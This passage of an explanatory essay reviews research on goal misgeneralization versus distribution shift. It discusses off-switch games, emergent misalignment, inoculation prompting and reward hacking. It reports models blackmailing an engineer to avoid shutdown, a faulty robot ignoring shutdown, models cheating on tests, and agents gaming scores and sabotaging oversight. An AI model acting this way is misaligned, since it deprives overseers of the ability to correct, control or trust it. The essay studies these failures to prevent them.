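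This is an advantage over decorrelated training, which needs correct rewards for the cases that distinguish the possible goals. Here the cases can come without rewards, so developers could collect them after deployment begins. But the unlabeled data still has to include such cases. If the coin is at the end in all the unlabeled levels too, the two predictors might disagree about the scenery instead.

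The list of candidates also has to include the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues (2023) argue in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* that when several goals fit the training data, a system selects the simplest, so a list of the simplest goals could contain only proxies. In the interview, Armstrong considers a system that learns about happiness from videos of happy people. "Make videos like these" will always fit the training data best, but Armstrong expects "make people happy" to be fairly high on the list for any system with a good model of the world. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and has not proved it.

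### When is asking worth the cost?

Suppose a system has two candidate goals, A and B. Acting gains 1 point if the intended goal is A and loses 3 if it is B, while doing nothing scores 0. The system can also ask a person which goal is intended, which loses 0.1 points, and then act if the answer is A and do nothing if it is B. If $p$ is the probability the system assigns to A, acting is worth $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$ on average, and asking is worth $p-0.1$.

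| Confidence in A | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | −2.80 | −0.05 | Do nothing |
| **50%** | −1.00 | 0.40 | Ask |
| **90%** | 0.60 | 0.80 | Ask |
| **99%** | 0.96 | 0.89 | Act |

Asking is the best choice when confidence in A is between 10 percent and about 97 percent. At 99 percent, the system acts without asking. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, because it will be wrong only once in 100 times and asking every time would lose more points than that one mistake. But if the goal is actually B, the system loses 3 points, a loss it could have avoided by asking. A system that is always 99 percent confident in A but right only half the time would lose an average of 1 point per decision, while asking would gain it 0.4. It can't discover its overconfidence by repeating the calculation, because the calculation uses its own confidence.

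Designers can make the system more cautious by raising the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 300 points instead of 3, acting at 99 percent confidence is worth −2.01, so the system asks. But at 99.99 percent confidence, acting is worth 0.97 and asking is worth 0.90, so it acts without asking. An agent with only one goal in its model, like the original CoinRun agent, is in effect 100 percent confident, so it would not ask however large the penalty was.

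When a system asks for help also matters if it can ask only a limited number of times. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could consult a language model, and the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. By then, every method had used all but about one of its requests, so the experiment could not show which method would have used later requests best.

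### The off-switch game

The most influential argument for deference uses the same reasoning. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Acting has a value $U$ to the person, which might be negative, and being off has a value of 0.

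If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}\ \ge\ 0$$

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative. That uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working, because it can infer from being switched off that the action was bad.

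If asking carries no penalty in the earlier example, a robot that is 99 percent confident gains 0.03 points by asking. The gain is positive, as the theorem requires, but a penalty of 0.1 points would outweigh it. A confident robot therefore has only a weak reason to defer.

Human error can also outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little error it can take. An assistant is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes its value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth $0.9\times45=40.5$, because Alice would approve 90 percent of the time and the hotel would then be worth 45 on average. But if Alice gives the wrong answer with probability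 $\epsilon$, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times45-0.1\,\epsilon\times5=40.5-41\epsilon$$

This falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. Neth adds that hearing Alice's answer would still be worthwhile if the assistant were free to ignore it, but deferring commits the assistant to following it.

Deferring can be the wrong choice even when the person makes no mistakes, if the system knows something the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which system the computer has. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks for approval, the pair can average at most 1 point.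 If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less.

### Carey's objection

These examples assume that the system has a sound model of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this assumption is likely to fail when an off switch matters most. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows.)

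In one of Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers made a sign error. If they did, the robot calculates the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$, which is 2 or 54.

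The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it rates the risky action highest under either value, so nothing it learns from the person can change its choice. It will also ignore an instruction to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

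Carey's robot has a worse problem than the system that was 99 percent confident in A. That system considered the right goal possible and would have asked if the stakes were high enough. The faulty robot is uncertain only among rewards that don't include the true one. A learned proxy could have the same effect as the sign error. An agent might be uncertain how best to reach the end of the level, and ask for directions, without ever considering that the goal might be the coin.

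Carey also considers several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will take a route on which the off switch doesn't work if one is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Designers could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot expected from continuing, but then it will avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code programmers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

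### Replies to Carey

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, and they left errors in the agent's model to future work. In a comment replying to Carey, a contributor to the blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* says that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. The contributor also argues against strict deference, because nobody wants an assistant that requests approval before every minor action, and prefers one that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. With that condition, the contributor concedes much of Carey's point, since errors in the agent's model are what make its uncertainty badly calibrated.

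The post also argues that failures of deference may be mild. Its main example is a robot that can propose many actions over time. When the person tells it to shut down, the robot may disobey and propose something else, because it could still be useful, but it does drop the plan the person rejected. In this example, the robot obeys if the person can answer "wait" as well as "shut down". Carey's faulty robot would fail more seriously, because it would carry out the rejected plan.

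Another reply is to give the system a wider range of models, so that it is more likely to have the right one. Commenters on the post suggest keeping several models of how people make decisions, or using methods that assume less about how they do. This would help with the kind of error Carey describes, and it resembles the search for several candidate goals. But Neth points out that the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward. If deference depends on the system's starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to specify those beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

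Designers could also make deference a separate goal. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a system separate objectives for deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The objectives have a strict order of priority, so a gain on a lower one cannot make up for a loss on a higher one. If deference ranks above the task, even a system that is 99 percent confident has a reason to defer. This addresses Carey's objection more directly than adding uncertainty does, because an error in the task reward no longer removes the reason to obey. But if designers train the deference objective rather than program it, it could misgeneralize too. An agent that earned reward for asking only on levels with strange scenery might learn to ask whenever the scenery is strange, rather than when its goal is ambiguous.

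### Do current agents ask?

Recent tests of language models show whether systems ask for clarification when they have the opportunity, although the tests concern ambiguous requests rather than proxies learned in training. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it, so detecting ambiguity is not enough to make a system defer. Giving the models relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

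Rarely asking for help isn't always a fault. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gave a coding agent a tool for consulting a human expert and left out more and more of the instructions. The agent used the tool in only 2 of 64 trials, but it did about as well without the tool as with it. The researchers think that the agent could fill the gaps from examples it had read, and that designing tasks with real ambiguity is an unsolved problem.

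When systems ask for clarification, they may ask the wrong thing. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left out part of what they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and no other model in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked across all tasks, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated.

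About 9 percent of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Agents that received a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

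## What has each framing contributed to work on language models?

In CoinRun, researchers know what they intended and can usually guess the proxy. A language model learns from an enormous range of text, so it is much harder to list what else a round of training might teach it. Since 2025, researchers have made considerable progress in finding out what a model learned and in changing it, but they rarely call their subject goal misgeneralization. Most write about how a model "generalizes", a word that suits both framings. They often study what a model has learned to pursue or to be, in line with the goal framing, and test the answer in new conditions, in line with the distribution-shift framing. That overlap doesn't show that either framing led them to their results.

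### Bad code and broad malice

Fine-tuning is a short round of further training that adapts an existing model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any case in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely.

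Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same pattern with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They tested each copy on 44 questions that might bring out malice or unethical advice. Asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

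The rate of misbehavior depends on the model, the data and the grader. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025), in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time but stayed coherent 99 percent of the time, so they had not simply lost their abilities. An emergently misaligned model also differs from one under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that it can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

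Two kinds of control experiment narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code or correct advice did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning alone is not responsible. Betley and colleagues also found that the broad misbehavior decreased when the requests had an educational context, which gave a legitimate reason for writing insecure code. The code was still insecure, but the context changed what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

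Emergent misalignment only partly fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal. Here the signal was deliberately wrong. But if the intended goal was to write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, then every training example is correct, and questions about anything else test whether the model learned that goal or a broader one, such as harming the user.

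Researchers who treat the problem as distribution shift would next measure how far the misbehavior spreads beyond code, what share of bad examples triggers it, and what extra data stops it. Those who treat it as goal misgeneralization would list descriptions that fit the training data equally well, such as "writes flawed code", "harms users" and "plays a villain", and look for evidence that distinguishes them. The educational control already provides some of this evidence, because it keeps the flawed code but removes the apparent malice.

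### Features for a character

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the difference inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a small number of features chosen from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

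The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's original training data. For each feature $i$, they calculated how much its average activation $z_i$ rose after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim E}\bigl[z_i^{\text{after}}(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim E}\bigl[z_i^{\text{before}}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is the set of 44 test questions. A large increase shows only that a feature changed along with the behavior. To test whether such features influenced the behavior, the researchers steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had large increases. Steering replaces the activations $h$ with $h+c\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $c$ sets the strength and sign of the change. They limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

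Ten features stood out. The most influential, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehavior. Among the models the team fine-tuned, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

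Their explanation is that the pretraining text contains many characters, some of them malicious, and the model learns to imitate them all. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening one of the malicious characters, which makes bad advice more likely but also brings out that character's other habits. This is a claim about inductive bias, since it offers a reason why training would favor "plays a villain" over the narrower description. The goal framing by itself does not predict that preference.

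Reinforcement learning provides further support. In the fine-tuning experiments, the model copied whole answers, which might have carried traces of malice. The researchers therefore trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to well-known jailbreak characters.

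But a persona isn't quite a goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. No single feature reproduced the whole pattern of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model. The team could predict and change behavior from what it found, which meets the practical aims of goal-level interpretability, but it found a mixture of characters and tones rather than an objective. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the problem as how models generalize from training to "a broader deployment distribution".

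Some of their most practical results are about data coverage and quality. They mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 75 percent bad examples for insecure code and at 25 percent for subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at only 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. Developers who monitor the feature could therefore detect a problem with a dataset before their usual tests do.

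Repairing the model took little data. The researchers continued training the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent. Training it instead on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5 percent. By Shah and colleagues' test, which counts a model as capable of what it can do after a little tuning, the misaligned model had kept the ability to behave well. Although the two scores were nearly equal, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code at the end of this training than the one trained on health advice. Good advice from another field seems to have suppressed the spread of the bad behavior more than the behavior itself.

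Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehavior looked like, a grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They could find the main features without the test questions, since the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that rose most on the fine-tuning data alone. But to show that these features mattered, they had to measure a misbehavior they already knew about, which would not be possible if nobody had noticed the misbehavior yet.

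Later studies have extended the persona explanation to other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62 percent and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

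A feature that researchers find in an already misaligned model might describe the change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with random directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the original model matters, because its activations on a test question could predict how aligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar ways on training and test questions. The difference between questions about code and questions about power, though obvious to a person, may matter less inside the model.

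Harmful fine-tuning might damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than move it toward a particular character as the persona explanation holds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing these possibilities by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how different characters answer a questionnaire. If the model's usual assistant character still became harmful, the collapse of its other characters could not be the whole cause.

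### Changing what an example teaches

The educational control suggests a way to prevent the problem. If a legitimate reason for insecure code limits what the model learns from it, developers might be able to supply such a reason for any unwanted trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting* with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training. They remove the instruction before testing the model.

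Researchers first tried a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learns both habits and carries them over to other conversations. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish but not the capitals.

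The loss function helps explain why this works. Fine-tuning reduces $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Suppose the model would normally answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time. The loss from the choice of language is then $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, and training will change the model a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 90 percent, the loss is only about 0.1, so training has little to correct. The instruction doesn't change the probability of the capitals, so the model still learns them.

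Inoculation is nearly the reverse of decorrelated training in games, which adds cases where two rules lead to different behavior. Inoculation includes the instruction in every training example, so "speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" fit the data equally well. The model already follows the second rule, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the first.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They used three datasets that cause it: insecure code, examples in which the model cheats on its tasks, and examples that express only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment. The models still showed the narrow trait without the instruction, probably because it described malice rather than the narrow trait itself, such as writing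 insecure code.

The examples of unusual tastes contained nothing harmful, but training on them made the model somewhat misaligned, and an instruction about malice prevented this. The result is hard to explain, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associated the answers with malicious intent. If so, developers can't identify all risky data by looking for harmful content.

Several controls support their account of how inoculation works. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code protected the model, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals, so a learned association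 is not always enough.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea by controlling which traits training encouraged. When training encouraged playful, brief answers, a model that was asked to be brief during training became almost as playful as one trained normally, but picked up almost none of the brevity. They also report that an instruction can be too strong. Their theory predicts that if an instruction brings out more of a trait than training is meant to produce, training will push the trait below its starting level.

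Inoculation doesn't require new answers, additional data or access to the model's internals. But someone has to name the unwanted trait, just as someone has to label the suspected proxy for group DRO. The description can be loose. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if a secret marker appeared in the prompt, an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented this without identifying the marker. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

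The suppressed trait can also come back. A one-line prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out misaligned answers in the inoculated insecure-code model. This suggests that inoculation sometimes ties a trait to particular contexts rather than preventing the model from learning it. Developers then still face distribution shift, because a user may later provide such a context by accident.

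Tan and colleagues call their aim "selective learning". They cite Shah and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization once, in a list of work on undesired generalization, but do not present their method as an application of it. They still have to ask what else the model might learn from these examples, which is close to the question the goal framing recommends.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the method removes the part of the activations along that direction during fine-tuning, so training can't reduce the loss by relying on the concept. Developers need interpretability tools to find the direction first. Yet the paper's title, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describes the method's purpose in terms of distribution shift. The two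 framings may address different parts of what researchers have treated as a single problem.

### When models learn to cheat

Developers do not normally fine-tune a model on insecure code, but they do use graders that a model can exploit. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what the user asked. Reward hacking starts from a faulty reward, unlike goal misgeneralization, but what the model learns from cheating may still affect its behavior elsewhere.

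The evidence on this is mixed. Tan and colleagues used a reward-hacking dataset from Taylor and colleagues (2025) that caused broad misalignment when models were fine-tuned on it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found a narrower effect. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight, which a developer relying on that test would have missed. The toxic persona feature also became more active.

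Correct grading may not prevent reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues used correct outcome labels but found more reward hacking when they removed the context that had explained the behavior in the training examples. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than most work on reward hacking is, because the labels were not at fault. It also agrees with the results on inoculation, since in both cases a model learns something different from the same answer when the explanation for that answer changes.

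### Good actions and good reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the most direct comparison of ways to improve a model's behavior in new situations. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried to remove it.

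The researchers considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behavior, or whether it had spread from training on other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while in the scenarios the model acted by itself and used software tools. They argue that in unfamiliar conditions the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

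This diagnosis uses both framings. "Insufficient coverage" is a term from distribution shift, but the explanation of what filled the gap refers to the character the model had learned to play, which is closer to goal misgeneralization. Kutasov and colleagues mostly write about generalization "out of distribution", and Anthropic describes the work as a study of how well safety training generalizes. Neither presents it as research on goal misgeneralization.

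They first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could pursue an assigned goal unethically, and kept only the transcripts in which it didn't do so. In another version, they prompted the assistant to reason about ethics, then removed the prompt before training. Finally, they built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

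| Added training data | Size | Misaligned behavior in tests |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | None | 22% |
| **Good actions in dilemmas like the test** | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **Good actions with better reasons** | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| **Good actions with better reasons, larger dataset** | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| **Advice to users who face dilemmas** | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

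The improvement in the second row is surprisingly small given the game experiments. These scenarios are distinguishing cases, because pursuing the assigned goal and behaving ethically lead to different actions. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough to make goal misgeneralization much rarer, but here thousands of examples of the right action achieved little. One possible reason is that an assistant that ignores a chance to commit blackmail may have rejected the idea or never considered it, and the action is the same either way. An explanation would make clear which happened.

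The advice data had almost the same effect as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with 1/28 as much text. Because the advice data resembled the test much less, its effect is better evidence of a broad change. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on test-like dilemmas, and that model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

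The benefit depended on the quality of the advice as well as on having users ask for it. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, it was 2 percent, which was within the margin of error of the full method. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reasons in the answers produced the benefit, but rewriting can also make an answer clearer or more consistent, and they say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work.

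They also tried to change the character that the model falls back on. Before fine-tuning a model on conversations, they trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These rates come from different models and tests than those in the table, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

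More varied training also helped, without any direct attempt to teach reasons. The researchers took conversations in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the task, and varied the instructions that came before each conversation. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail test and similar ones, and these gains came on top of those from the documents and the advice data. Varying the training data is standard advice under the distribution-shift framing.

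*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a model from economics to analyze when training should aim to change an agent's preferences and when it should simply cover more situations. A principal, such as an AI developer, chooses which situations to train and what the agent should do in them. The agent follows its training in those situations and acts on its bias elsewhere. Training may change that bias, and the new bias minimizes a weighted average of the agent's losses as measured by its old bias and its new one.

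A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the principal wants the agent to choose 0, but the agent's bias leads it to choose 1. The principal can train half of all situations, losses are squared errors, and the two weights are equal. If the principal trains the action $a$, the agent's new bias is

$$b=\frac{1+a}{2}$$

Training the ideal action, $a=0$, leaves a bias of 0.5 and gives the principal an average loss of $\tfrac12(0)^2+\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$. Training $a=-0.2$ reduces the bias to 0.4 and the average loss to 0.10. The principal accepts a small error in trained situations to get better behavior in the others.

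Gao and Wolitzky find that optimal training in their main model includes such overcorrection and the choice of situations for their effect on the rest. But if the agent's bias could take any form, training in one situation would imply nothing reliable about another, and the principal should train the situations where training helps most. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the best policy may be no training at all. Their model treats an AI as having preferences of its own, so it belongs more clearly to the goal framing than the experiments do. It also shows that the goal framing's advice to teach a principle rather than cover cases holds only if the model's possible motives are limited enough for the principle to carry over.

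### Automated searches for a remedy

Another Anthropic project, described by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), relied much less on theories about what a model has learned. They assigned AI agents to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

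According to Anthropic, the agents found fixes for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the researchers had withheld, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. If a model were honest in 60 percent of cases, for example, closing 85 percent of the gap would raise this to 94 percent, and closing 20 percent would raise it to 68 percent. The agents could improve their ideas through repeated testing, so the comparison reflects more than the quality of each group's first ideas.

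The researchers judged success by whether scores stayed high under new conditions, the standard associated with distribution shift. That standard doesn't require knowing what goal the model pursued before or after. This is a strong reason to measure behavior directly, at least for failures that researchers can already describe and score. Kutasov and colleagues also started from a measurable failure, but their main lesson was that fixing the measured behavior might leave related misbehavior in place. The withheld tests in the automated study reduce that worry but don't remove it, because they cover only failures that someone had thought to test.

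Automated research can also create its own proxy problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, a research organization. When researchers told agents to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly and sometimes raised the score but missed the purpose of the task. A single run could produce a couple of hundred proposed code changes, and people who read them often misunderstood what had happened.

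Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less encouraged by recent progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which include both a narrow fix and a broader one, but it suggests that broader fixes are still hard to achieve reliably. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain every mechanism in a model toward finding the causes of particular misbehavior, detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, and anticipating how training will affect its alignment.

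## Why do researchers disagree about the framing?

Few researchers reject either framing outright. The 2025 survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems and argues that researchers can often adapt methods from one field to the other. Researchers disagree about which framing should guide work on systems more capable than today's. The answer depends on whether trained systems have goals, whether competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a distinct danger, whether developers can sample deployment in advance, whether average or worst-case behavior matters more, and whether progress needs a measurable benchmark. Experiments could settle much of the dispute about goals and sampling, but the choice between average and worst case depends mainly on what a researcher wants to prevent.

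*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early statement of the robustness view. It describes a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and could do a lot of harm if it used them in an office. This could happen even if the robot has the right goal, because it may fail to recognize that its experience no longer applies. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a different worry, that training could produce a system with an objective of its own.

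### Do trained systems have goals?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. But a network trained on a harder task might learn to plan, because planning helps it score well. It would then have an internal objective, called a mesa-objective, that no programmer wrote.

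Once training ends, the original reward no longer affects what such a network does. Its plans depend on the mesa-objective, which may have agreed with the reward only in training. The network can still plan well in new conditions where the two no longer agree, and this is the main argument for studying goals separately from skills. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced humans, some of whom decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny, and they acknowledge that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

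In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject what they call "goal realism", the view that goals are more fundamental than behavior and explain it. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits, each triggered by certain contexts, and that a goal is a summary people may apply afterwards.

Belrose and Pope's best example is a hospital planning system that does contain a search and an objective. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope expect that searching more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the hospital's administrator. The internal objective would therefore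 be a poor guide to how the whole system behaves. This is a good argument against assuming that an inner objective leads to far-reaching schemes, but it is less reassuring about ordinary failures, since the patient still wouldn't get the operation.

Alex Turner accepts that AIs will learn values but objects to how Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem into outer alignment, which means making the reward match what designers want, and inner alignment, which means making the learned objective match the reward. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment. In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022), Turner argues that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes a network, as a chisel shapes a statue, and need not resemble the result. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting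 its front paws, even though that isn't the behavior the trainer ultimately wants.

On this view, a learned goal that differs from the reward isn't necessarily a failure. Turner points out that people don't simply pursue whatever activates the brain's reward circuitry, and gives the example of a soldier who dies to protect friends. Turner expects AIs to learn many values, as people do, and thinks some of them could be good. The central problem is then to control predictably how an AI generalizes. This resembles the distribution-shift framing, except that Turner wants researchers to study how training forms values inside the network, which a test score alone can't show.

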